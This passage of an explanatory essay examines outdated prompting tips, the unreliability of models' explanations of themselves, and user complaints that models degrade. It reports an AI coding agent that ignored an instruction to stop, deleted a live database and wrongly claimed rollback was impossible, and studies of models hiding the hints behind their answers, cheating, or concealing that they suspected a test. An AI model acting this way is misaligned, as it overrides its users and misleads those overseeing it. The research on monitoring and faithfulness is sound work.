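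Later research confirmed that the benefit depends on the task. *To CoT or not to CoT* combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests on 14 models, and found that a chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, models did almost equally well with and without one unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Adding "think step by step" to every prompt therefore helped with arithmetic but did almost nothing on many other tasks.

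### Models that reason unprompted

Developers then made "think step by step" largely unnecessary. They had models write many chains of thought for problems whose answers a program can check, then adjusted the weights to make the chains that led to right answers more probable. A model with enough of this training writes a long chain of thought for a hard problem whether or not the user asks for one. OpenAI released its first reasoning model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, a little over two years after Kojima and colleagues published their results.

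We can work out what this does to the value of the phrase. Let *s* be the share of problems on which the model writes out its working without being told to, and suppose that the phrase makes it do so every time. Then

gain from the phrase = (1 − *s*) × (accuracy with working − accuracy without)

Kojima and colleagues compared the phrase with a prompt for an immediate answer, so *s* was about zero and the gain on MultiArith was the full 61 points. If the same model had written out its working 95 per cent of the time anyway, the phrase would have added only about three points. Written working would have helped just as much, but the model would rarely have needed the phrase to produce it.

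In 2025, Wharton Generative AI Labs measured the declining benefit of asking models to think step by step. In models without built-in reasoning, the prompt improved answers modestly on average but also made them more variable, possibly because a long chain of thought gives random sampling more chances to change the answer. Reasoning models became only marginally more accurate and took 20 to 80 per cent longer to reply.

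There is also little room left for improvement on the old benchmarks. In *chain-of-thought in large language models*, the blogger bythyag tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several versions of GPT-4 with and without step-by-step examples in the prompt. The models scored 93 to 96 per cent either way on GSM8K and a set of commonsense questions. They may have written out their working even without the examples, the problems may have been easy for them, or these well-known questions may have been in their training data.

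People had good evidence, at least for mathematics and logic, when they came to believe that "think step by step" improves a model's answers, but the belief became mostly wrong as models changed. The alpha model was wrong from the start, because wild wolves were already living in families when Schenkel watched his captive pack. Anyone who knew why "think step by step" worked could have predicted its decline as soon as models began writing out their working unasked, but knowing only that it worked gave people no reason to drop it.

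Everyday use is unlikely to correct the mistake, because a reasoning model thinks at length with or without the phrase, just as a house gets warm whether or not its owner believes the valve theory. Users can also take the extra waiting time as a sign of more careful thought. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so users couldn't read it to find out what the phrase had changed. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* criticised that decision as a big step backwards for developers. Even visible reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer.

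### The developers' guides

The companies that build models are best placed to correct such beliefs. They know when a model's training changes and can update a web page the same day, while Mech had to wait decades for his book to go out of print. Their guides have now moved away from both tips, to different degrees.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers its newest models, still recommends giving Claude a role but says only that this focuses its "behavior and tone". OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* gives similar advice under the heading of personality. On chain-of-thought prompting, OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for o1 and its successors, tells people to simplify their prompts. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, since replaced by a guide to a newer version, does the same.

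| Developer | Roles | "Think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Set a role to focus behaviour and tone | Use it as a fallback when the model's own thinking is off |
| OpenAI | Use personality to shape tone, not to make up for unclear goals | Leave it out with reasoning models, where it can sometimes hinder |
| Google | Check the persona for conflicts with other instructions | Use the setting for the level of thinking and a simpler prompt |

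Developers now mostly ask for more thought through a setting rather than in the prompt. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* contains neither of the old tips. Developers can instead choose how much effort the model puts into reasoning, up to a level called "max". On some models they can still turn reasoning off, and "think step by step" may well be useful again there. On others, the wording of the prompt has much less control over reasoning than it used to. Anthropic found that telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly didn't stop it from thinking first at medium effort or above. Several of Anthropic's newest models may also decline a request to write out their reasoning in the answer.

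The corrected guides give no figures to support their advice on roles and chains of thought, so readers have to take it on trust, as they did the old advice. Anthropic no longer promises accuracy in its section on roles, but it doesn't mention there that an earlier guide did. A reader who learned the tip from that guide could read the new one and notice only that Anthropic still recommends roles.

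The guides also keep parts of the old advice alongside the new. In its November 2025 post, Anthropic called heavy-handed role prompting "often unnecessary" and preferred built-in thinking to the step-by-step phrase. But the same post also taught the phrase for cases where built-in thinking isn't available or the user wants to review the reasoning, and used fundraising emails as its example. Writing an email involves no equations, so the research gives little reason to expect much benefit. Google's *Thinking prompting guide* still includes a prompt that begins by calling the model an expert in botany. It then tells the model to look at leaf shape, flower structure and stems, and that instruction may well be the only part that helps.

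The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* noted that role definitions, which people had dismissed as outdated, were back at the top of OpenAI's recommended prompt structure. OpenAI uses them to set how the assistant sounds and works with people, so this isn't a return to the theory of hidden expertise. But someone who glances at a sample prompt that opens with a role can't tell why the role is there.

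In its guide, OpenAI tells developers who move to GPT-5.5 to start with the smallest prompt that does the job instead of carrying over every old instruction. Anthropic's guide tells readers to retest any technique that names a particular model before using it on another. This advice is more useful than any single tip, because a tip that works on one model may not work on the next.

### Old advice in new guides

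Some teachers and journalists have passed the corrections on. *Prompting o1*, a lesson on the course website DeepLearning.AI, tells students that they can skip phrases like "think step by step" with that model. The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says* gave the same advice and explained that reasoning models have already learned from chains of thought in training. *You're prompting Gemini 3 wrong, according to Google's new user guide*, on the consumer technology site Tom's Guide, relayed Google's advice to keep prompts concise.

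The same site also published *I created one Gemini 3 prompt that works in absolutely any situation*, which recommends a master prompt that sets up a persona. Sheetly's *Anthropic Prompt Engineering Cheat Sheet* (2025) lists both assigning a role and "Think step-by-step" among its core principles, although it was last updated on December 24, six weeks after Anthropic played down both. MindStudio presents its rules as coming directly from Anthropic's documentation, but it calls assigning a role "one of the most reliable ways to improve output quality", a much stronger claim than Anthropic now makes.

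These few pages show that the old advice still circulates, but not how common it is or how many readers follow it. Some of the advice also comes from the developers. According to Marketing AI Institute's *Google Just Released an Insanely Valuable Prompting Guide*, a Google handbook of more than 40 pages for general users lists persona first among the four parts of a good prompt, although it adds that a prompt doesn't need all four. Short lists like this are easy to remember and copy without their qualifications.

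Chatbots may spread the advice too. Roberto (2026), in *Asking AI Chatbots to Adopt an Expert Persona Doesn't Work*, writes that Claude and ChatGPT recommend expert personas to their users. The models may have learned to do this from the years of prompting guides in their training data. A model that has learned an outdated tip may keep recommending it even after developers delete the tip from their website.

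## Asking a model why it did something

People also ask chatbots why they made a mistake, and may treat the reply as a finding about the cause. The reply is a self-report, a term for anything a model writes about its own workings, reasons or states. Self-reports are sometimes correct, but a wrong one can sound as convincing as a correct one.

### The agent that "panicked"

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent, a language model that can run commands as well as write text. Lemkin had told it to stop making changes, but it deleted his live database. According to SFist (2025), he posted screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment". According to the AI Incident Database, he asked it to rate the severity of those actions on a 100-point scale.

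The agent correctly told Lemkin that the database was gone and that it had ignored his instructions. But it said that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of a project, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The rollback worked. The Stack quotes a description of the feature as covering "any database changes", so there was reason to doubt the agent even before anyone tried a rollback. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options it had.

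Nobody can tell from the screenshots whether the agent panicked. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the prompt presumably contained his instructions, a record of the agent's commands and his complaint. A stranger who read the same text could have written the same confession, since people who break something important often say they panicked. "Panicked" might still be partly right, because Anthropic's researchers made a Claude model cheat more often by strengthening a "desperate" pattern inside it. But no one reported looking for a similar pattern in Replit's agent.

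### The guilty look

Dog owners have long relied on a similar confession. An owner comes home to a chewed shoe, the dog lowers its head and looks away, and the owner concludes that the dog knows it did something wrong. In 2009 the dog researcher Alexandra Horowitz tested this conclusion with 14 pet dogs in *Disambiguating the "guilty look"*.

Each owner told the dog not to eat a treat and left the room. While the owner was away, the experimenter either let the dog have the treat or took it away. The experimenter then told the owner, sometimes falsely, whether the dog had obeyed. Owners scolded dogs they thought had disobeyed and greeted the others in a friendly way, so an owner's response didn't always match what the dog had done.

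In Horowitz's experiment, dogs that had eaten a forbidden treat looked no guiltier than dogs that hadn't. Dogs looked guiltier when their owners scolded them, and scolding affected the innocent dogs more than the guilty ones. At home, owners mostly scold dogs that have done something wrong, so the look appears to follow the misdeed. Horowitz could separate the effects of scolding and misbehaving only by having some owners scold dogs that had done nothing wrong.

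Many owners say that their dogs look guilty before anyone has scolded them. A dog could do this because it has learned that it gets scolded when its owner returns to a mess on the floor. Julie Hecht and two colleagues tested the owners' claim in 2012. Owners who had only their dog's greeting to go on couldn't tell whether it had eaten food while they were away.

Users likewise tend to ask a model to explain itself after it has failed, often by accusing it. An equivalent of Horowitz's test would be to show an agent a log in which some other program deleted the database, and accuse the agent in the same words. If it confessed just as readily, the confession would be a response to the accusation. Unlike a dog's look, a model's explanation makes specific claims that someone can check.

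### Hints that go unmentioned

A user who can read a reasoning model's chain of thought may not need to ask for reasons afterwards. Researchers test whether the chain of thought contains the real reasons by planting one themselves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which they ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint at the start, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is an option the model didn't choose the first time. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

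In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with planted hints. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that both models often failed to mention what had driven their answers, and that they acknowledged the influence of some types of hint as little as 25 per cent of the time.

Some switches to the hinted answer happen by chance. Suppose a model changes its answer on 12 per cent of four-option questions when asked again without a hint, and moves to each of the other three options equally often. It would move to the hinted option on 4 per cent of questions even if the hint had no effect. If it moves there on 40 per cent of questions when the hint is present, about one switch in ten is due to chance, and in those cases the chain of thought is accurate without mentioning the hint. That is far too few to explain why a model would omit the hint three times out of four. With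 a weak hint, though, chance could account for most of the switches.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can leave out the hint and still be faithful. The model may have used the steps it wrote down, even if the professor's opinion also influenced its answer. This is a good defence of chains of thought as a partial record. But a user who wants to know why the model chose C would still be misled, because the model would have chosen a different answer without the professor's opinion.

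Some newer models do mention hints, but only in their thinking, where many users won't look. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared several open models' thinking with their answers. The table shows, in per cent, how often the three most extreme models acknowledged the hint.

| Model | In its thinking | In its answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8 | 5.3 |

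These figures come from a keyword search, which may count a chain of thought that only repeats the hint while restating the question. The choice of method affects results a lot in this research. When the same study used another language model to judge whether chains of thought were faithful, it got 69.7 per cent overall, while a partly keyword-based method gave 82.6 per cent. But the gap between thinking and answers is too large to be only an effect of the method, so a person who reads only the answer can miss a reason the model had already written down.

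Chains of thought may also be getting less informative. Lindsey reported in December 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

A planted hint can show that an explanation left something out. To find out whether a model used the method it describes, researchers have to examine its internal activity. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, breaking the activity down into recognisable concepts and tracing how these influenced one another and the answer.

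When Claude added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, the researchers found two paths working at the same time. One estimated the size of the sum and the other worked out its last digit. Suppose the estimate is between 88 and 97. Since 6 plus 9 ends in 5, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range with the right ending. But when they asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, in which you add the 6 and the 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

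Both methods give 95, so nobody could have discovered the difference by checking Claude's arithmetic. The explanation is also a good lesson in addition. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own internal method for doing them.

Anthropic says that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and may introduce distortions. So the researchers could have missed a path that does carry the 1. For some other tasks, they checked their reading by changing concepts inside the model. For example, Claude named Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas, but when they replaced the "Texas" concept with "California", it answered Sacramento. This is stronger evidence than just finding the "Texas" concept in the model, because it shows that the intermediate step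 affected the answer.

The same research found that Claude's written reasoning was sometimes accurate and sometimes invented. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched the computation the researchers saw inside the model. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate, its written steps sometimes included a calculation they found no trace of. If they supplied a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead there. A reader could find all of these explanations equally careful.

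Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people, too, often give plausible but false accounts of why they acted as they did. In later experiments, people sometimes failed to notice that an experimenter had swapped the thing they chose for something else. A model's mistaken explanation is therefore no sign that it was lying, or that it differs from us in this respect.

### Concepts placed inside a model

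Some self-reports do depend on what is happening inside the model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments, first published in 2025, on nine Claude models. Lindsey found a pattern of internal activity for each of 50 words, much as Anthropic's researchers later did for emotions. He then added one of these patterns to a model's activity while asking whether it detected an "injected thought". Because he knew which word's pattern he had added, he could tell whether the model's report was right.

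Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time when the injection was at the best strength and place in the network. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, because it could otherwise have inferred the injection from its own output. This happened in one trial, where the model first denied any injection, then described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then remarked that this was odd.

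An injected pattern might also make a model more likely to say yes to any question, so Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions that Claude would normally answer with no. Claude did not say yes more often.

If this result held outside the laboratory, a positive report would be much more informative than a denial. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3 per cent, so a positive report probably multiplies the odds that something is there by at least 0.20 ÷ 0.03, or about 7. A denial multiplies them by about 0.80 ÷ 1, or 0.8, so it is very weak evidence that nothing unusual happened.

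However, users don't normally tell a model that someone may have injected a concept into its network. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes in 42 per cent of trials with an injection, compared with 20 per cent without one. Only two of its 50 answers suggested any awareness of the injected concept. Even when a model identified the concept correctly, Lindsey could not verify the rest of its description, such as a claim that the thought felt intrusive. He thinks the model may invent such details.

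Another of his experiments comes closer to asking a model why it did something. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a conversation as if Claude had written it, and Claude then called it an accident. When he also injected the "bread" pattern into Claude's internal activity before that point, Claude tended to accept the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal activity, not only on the text. The experiment also shows that such a report can be wrong, because Claude had not chosen the word in either case.

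### What the follow-ups found

Other researchers repeated the injection experiment with models whose weights anyone can download. Several got similar detection results but questioned what they meant. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that apparent success at yes-or-no detection could come entirely from a general shift in the model's outputs. Lindsey had ruled out this problem for Claude by asking unrelated questions. However, a small Llama model could also identify, far more often than chance, which of ten sentences the researchers had disturbed, but only when they injected the pattern at an early layer.

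*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) uses much the same logic as Horowitz. In Lindsey's trials, "someone changed my internal activity" and "something is odd here" were true on exactly the same occasions. So Singh and colleagues added trials in which they changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with some subject. Two models that had seemed to detect injections, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of change apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be noticing that something is unusual. They couldn't test Claude, because outsiders have no access to its internal activity.

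*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could often detect that a concept had been injected without being able to name it. The models then tended to make up a common, concrete concept, such as "apple". Noticing that something is odd would still be useful, but it wouldn't tell a user what caused an error.

A third result suggests that models sometimes have more information than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model, which then almost always denied that anything had happened. Yet signs of the injection were present inside the model until they faded in its last layers. When the researchers added a document to the prompt arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per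 cent, with almost no increase in false alarms. The model also got better at guessing which of nine concepts had been injected. Its guesses carried 1.05 bits of information, compared with about 3.2 bits (log₂ 9) for perfect identification, so they were far better than chance but usually not reliable.

A model's answers about itself may therefore depend on what else is in the prompt. The extra document improved the Qwen model's answers, but a user can't tell whether a given prompt will do the same or encourage the model to make something up.

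In the largest of these tests, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) took more than 78,000 measurements on eight models, all much smaller than the leading ones, and asked them whether their computation had changed. In the main comparison, their answers scored 50.07 per cent at separating altered runs from unaltered ones, where guessing scores 50. But a simple program that read the internal activity of two of the models could tell the difference 75 per cent of the time for one and 96 per cent for the other. Ferrara also trained one model to report such changes, and it did so almost perfectly.

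One model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its lower confidence in that answer after a real change revealed some of the information. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) found a similar gap between state and report when researchers injected a pattern for pain into a model. The pattern changed how the model behaved, and the model could learn to name it, but asking about it raised the rate of reports by at most 2.2 percentage points over matched comparisons.

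These results don't rule out better introspection in bigger models, and Lindsey's best results came from the most capable models he tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the evidence mixed. In one experiment it mentions, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, each model's judgments matched its own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgments did.

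None of the experiments shows a model giving a reliable account of why it took a complicated action several minutes earlier, which is what Lemkin wanted from Replit's agent.

### Translating the activity into text

Since a model's activity can contain information that its answers leave out, another approach is to translate the activity directly into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model to do this together. One turns a list of numbers from inside the original model into a written description. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, since an accurate reconstruction suggests that the description contained the right information.

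Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods, which was necessary because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. The translator is a language model, so it too can write something plausible but wrong.

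In his December 2026 update, Lindsey wrote that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving workable and that Anthropic now uses such tools for some of its monitoring of models in use. But his team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. He wrote that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. His team now looks for the answer in the model's internal activity, which an ordinary chatbot user can't examine.

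### Checking the explanation

A model's explanation can still save the user time if it points to something they can check. Suppose a coding agent says it deleted a table because an earlier query had returned nothing. The log will show whether the query came back empty. If the query returned rows, the explanation is wrong. An empty result doesn't prove the explanation right, because the agent could have read about that result in the same log after deleting the table.

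To find out whether the empty result mattered, the user can run the task again on a copy of the database, 20 times with an empty result and 20 times with a normal one. If the agent deletes the table in eight of the first 20 runs and none of the others, the explanation has passed the test. If the query result made no difference, the chance that all eight deletions would fall in the first group is only about 1 in 600. This test works whether or not the agent has any insight into itself.

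Prompt writers can use self-reports in the same way. In a long prompt, a model may identify two conflicting instructions that the writer missed. If it attributes a strange answer to one of them, the writer can delete that instruction and check whether strange answers become rarer over many runs.

Asking the same question again is a weaker check. If the model gives a different reason each time, most of the reasons are probably wrong or incomplete, but a model could say every time that it added two numbers by carrying the 1 and be wrong every time. You learn more by giving the log to a different model and asking why the agent acted as it did. If the second model gives the same explanation, the agent's account may still be correct, but it isn't evidence that the agent knows more about its reasons than the log shows.

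Replit could protect its customers' data without knowing whether its agent had deleted data because it panicked. According to Fortune, chief executive Amjad Masad announced that the company would automatically separate customers' live databases from the ones used in development. Replit also improved rollbacks and began work on a mode for planning changes with the agent without risking live code.

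## Complaints that a model has become lazy or worse

Users sometimes say that a model has become lazy or stupid over several weeks, and many suspect the company of weakening it to save money. Asking the model what changed is little help, since it normally has no record of how it used to answer, so users compare it with what they remember and guess at the cause. In several cases something had changed, but it wasn't what users suspected.

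### Five hundred prime numbers

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by the summer many enthusiasts were convinced that it had got worse. According to Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a widely viewed claim was that OpenAI had degraded the model to save computing time and cost. OpenAI issued a clear denial, which believers took as gaslighting.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then seemed to confirm the complaints. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, which were both available because OpenAI offered developers dated copies of its models, called snapshots. One test asked whether a number such as 17077 was prime, and told the model to think step by step before answering yes or no. In the first version of the study, the March snapshot correctly labelled 97.6 per cent of 500 primes and the June snapshot 2.4 per cent,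 according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the Normal Tech article, noticed that all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always printed "yes" would have scored 100 per cent. When they gave the models 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March snapshot called almost all of them prime too, and the June snapshot called almost all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both snapshots were guessing and that only the usual guess had changed. The March snapshot's written working supported this, because it listed the possible factors of 19997 without dividing by any of them.

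Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers of their own to a revised version of the study. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, calculated from their detailed results.

| GPT-4 snapshot | Primes | Composites | All 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6 | 70.4 | 84.0 |
| June 2023 | 2.4 | 99.8 | 51.1 |

On these numbers the March snapshot did much better than guessing. The two tests gave different results because they used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, of which about 95 per cent have a factor below 30 and more than half are even. The March snapshot could apparently spot many easy composites and called nearly everything else prime. The June snapshot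 didn't show even this modest skill on the same prompt.

### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor explained the change by distinguishing a model's capability, which is what it can do given a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, which is what it does with a particular prompt. In their account, a model gets its capabilities from the first stage of training, which is too expensive to repeat, while companies regularly redo the cheaper later training that shapes its behaviour. An update can therefore make a model answer a familiar prompt badly even though it could still do the task if asked differently. Developers now also use later training to teach models to reason, so the two stages are less distinct than they were.

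The length of the answers is the best evidence that the model's behaviour changed. The March snapshot's answers averaged 638 characters for each number, and the June snapshot's averaged four. The June snapshot had stopped writing out its working, although it was prompted to.

Another of the study's tasks shows how much this matters. A number is "happy" if adding up the squares of its digits, and repeating this with each result, eventually gives 1. Chen and colleagues asked how many happy numbers there were in short ranges, with and without an instruction to think step by step. These are the percentages GPT-4 got right:

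| GPT-4 snapshot | Straight answer | Told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 27.0 | 83.6 |
| June 2023 | 32.0 | 35.2 |

When the March and June snapshots both answered straight away, the June one did slightly better. The large drop appeared only when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the June snapshot mostly didn't provide. Its answers averaged ten characters, compared with more than 2,000 for the March snapshot.

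None of this proves that the June snapshot could still do the calculation. Proving it would have required a prompt that got the snapshot to write out its working, and neither team reported finding one. Normal Tech was right that the study contained no evidence of lost capability, but the capability might still have declined.

The programming results are a clearer case. Only 10 per cent of the June snapshot's programs ran as written, down from 52 per cent in March, because the model now put formatting marks around the code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70 per cent passed. A developer whose software ran the model's output directly would have seen many more failures, while someone copying code out of a chat window might have seen fewer.

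The study therefore supported users who said that GPT-4 had changed, but not the theory that OpenAI had weakened it to save money. Zaharia confirmed that the team wasn't suggesting OpenAI had done so. OpenAI conceded in July that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse" (quoted by Genetic Literacy Project).

The software developer Willison (2023) thought it was more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing flaws that had always been there. This could also be true, since comparing two snapshots can't show why any particular user was disappointed. He was more troubled by the lack of release notes, which left developers building on a model that changed every few months without explanation.

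### The winter break

By December 2023, users were complaining that ChatGPT had become lazy. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported that some users had noticed it refusing to complete tasks after Thanksgiving. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints on X, writing "This certainly isn't intentional" and adding that model behaviour can be unpredictable and that it was looking into a fix.

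According to Science Times (2023), a ChatGPT user called Mike Swoopskee wondered whether the model seemed lazy because it had learned from its training data that people slow down in December and put off bigger projects until the new year. The idea has some basis, since models learn patterns from what people write and a chatbot's prompt often includes the date.

Rob Lynch, who worked for a legal data company, tested whether GPT-4 Turbo gave shorter answers when told that it was December. In a post that Willison (2023) reproduced, he describes giving the model the same programming task 477 times with an instruction saying that it was May and 477 times with one saying that it was December. The average length of the answers was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, about 5 per cent less. A t-test put the probability of such a gap arising by chance at less than one in four million.

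Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the lengths didn't follow the bell-shaped distribution that a t-test assumes. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that he used a more suitable test and found no significant difference. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* adds that he couldn't reproduce Lynch's result and thought the gap was too small for users to notice.

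The objection about the t-test is weak, because averages of 477 answers follow a bell curve closely even if single answers don't, unless a few are extremely long. The failed replication matters more, but how much depends on its size. Judging by Lynch's figures, the length of single answers typically varied by about 630 either side of the average. A second experiment would need about 140 answers for each month to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 212, and a smaller one could easily miss a real difference.

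Even a confirmed gap between May and December would be poor evidence for a winter break, because small changes in a prompt often alter the answer and Lynch compared only two months. The theory predicts that December should stand out from the other eleven months, and that August, when many people are also on holiday, might be low as well. Running all twelve months would have tested this.

A 5 per cent difference in length is also very different from refusing to finish a task, so the winter break could be real and still not explain the complaints. According to CFO Dive, James Zou, who co-wrote the GPT-4 study, thought the laziness was comparable to the unintended changes his team had found in July.

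### Three faults at Anthropic

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude began reporting worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces these complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the model.

The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take much longer prompts, and from August 5 some ordinary requests went to the servers configured for it. At first this affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 per cent. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The system also tended to send a user's follow-up messages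 to the same server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others had none.

The second fault began on August 25 with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the text. A few people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply, and others got obvious errors in code. The fault affected two Opus models for three days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week. Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests it affected.

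The third bug was in the step that picks the next token. The software first finds the most probable tokens with a quick approximate method, which on some TPU servers occasionally returned completely wrong results and could exclude the most probable token. Engineers had seen a related problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed it, believing that they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding. The workaround had been effective, but their explanation of why was incomplete. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to two other models, though Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 and again does not say what share of requests was affected.

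Anthropic's own tests missed the three faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer can still be right. An average can also hide a rare fault. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of a benchmark right when requests are routed correctly and only 40 per cent when they are misrouted. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.008 × 40, or about a third of a point, which is too little to notice among the ordinary variation between runs. In the worst hour it would have fallen by 6.4 points, but Anthropic did not run its quality tests continuously on the live system. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

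Some users had accused Anthropic of degrading Claude on purpose, and Willison (2025) noted that the company addressed this directly. "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load," it wrote in its full account. If so, the decline those users noticed was real but not deliberate. Anyone who blamed Anthropic's handling of heavy traffic was fairly close, since a change to that system had spread the first fault.

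OpenAI ran a similar investigation that autumn, after complaints about its programming agent Codex, and found no single large cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) lists several small ones. Codex did slightly worse on tests when it ran on some older hardware. A bug that could make the model switch languages in mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. When a conversation grew too long, Codex replaced it with a summary, and repeated summaries made the model less accurate. More sessions were growing long enough to be summarised, and users were also connecting more outside tools to Codex, which OpenAI advises against. For some people, the decline may have been real but partly caused by changes in how they used the product.

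### The complaints of 2026

The following spring, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again reported three causes. This time they were in Claude Code and related products, and developers who used the models directly were unaffected.

| Change to Claude Code | Began | Ended | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default level of reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Users found it less intelligent |
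| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | It became forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to keep text short | April 16 | April 20 | Scores fell 3 per cent on one test |

The bug came from an attempt to save time when someone returned to a conversation after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, but it cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working without the reasons for what it had already done. The bug also used up people's usage limits faster, which some users had reported as a separate problem. An unrelated change to the display had hidden the bug in most of the sessions where staff might have caught it, and many staff were not using the same version as the public. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found its effect only when they removed lines from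 the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests.

Willison (2026) commented that the complaints were grounded in real problems, but that the models themselves were not the cause. The product was running the same weights with worse instructions and less time to reason, which changed the models' behaviour but not their capability.

Users of other companies' models made similar complaints that year. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user said the model used to work for hours at its highest setting but now stopped sooner. In *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, another suspected that OpenAI had cut reasoning time to reduce the load on its servers, but called this speculation. In May, according to AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, the head of Codex announced that his team had "found and fixed two issues" that could explain about 48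 hours of worse performance. OpenAI didn't disclose what the issues were, so users couldn't check their theories against them.

In August, The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026) collected a week of Reddit complaints about Perplexity, DeepSeek, Gemini, Codex and Claude. A blog devoted to the downsides of AI will find such posts in any week, so the collection shows that the complaint is common but not that all five products got worse at the same time.

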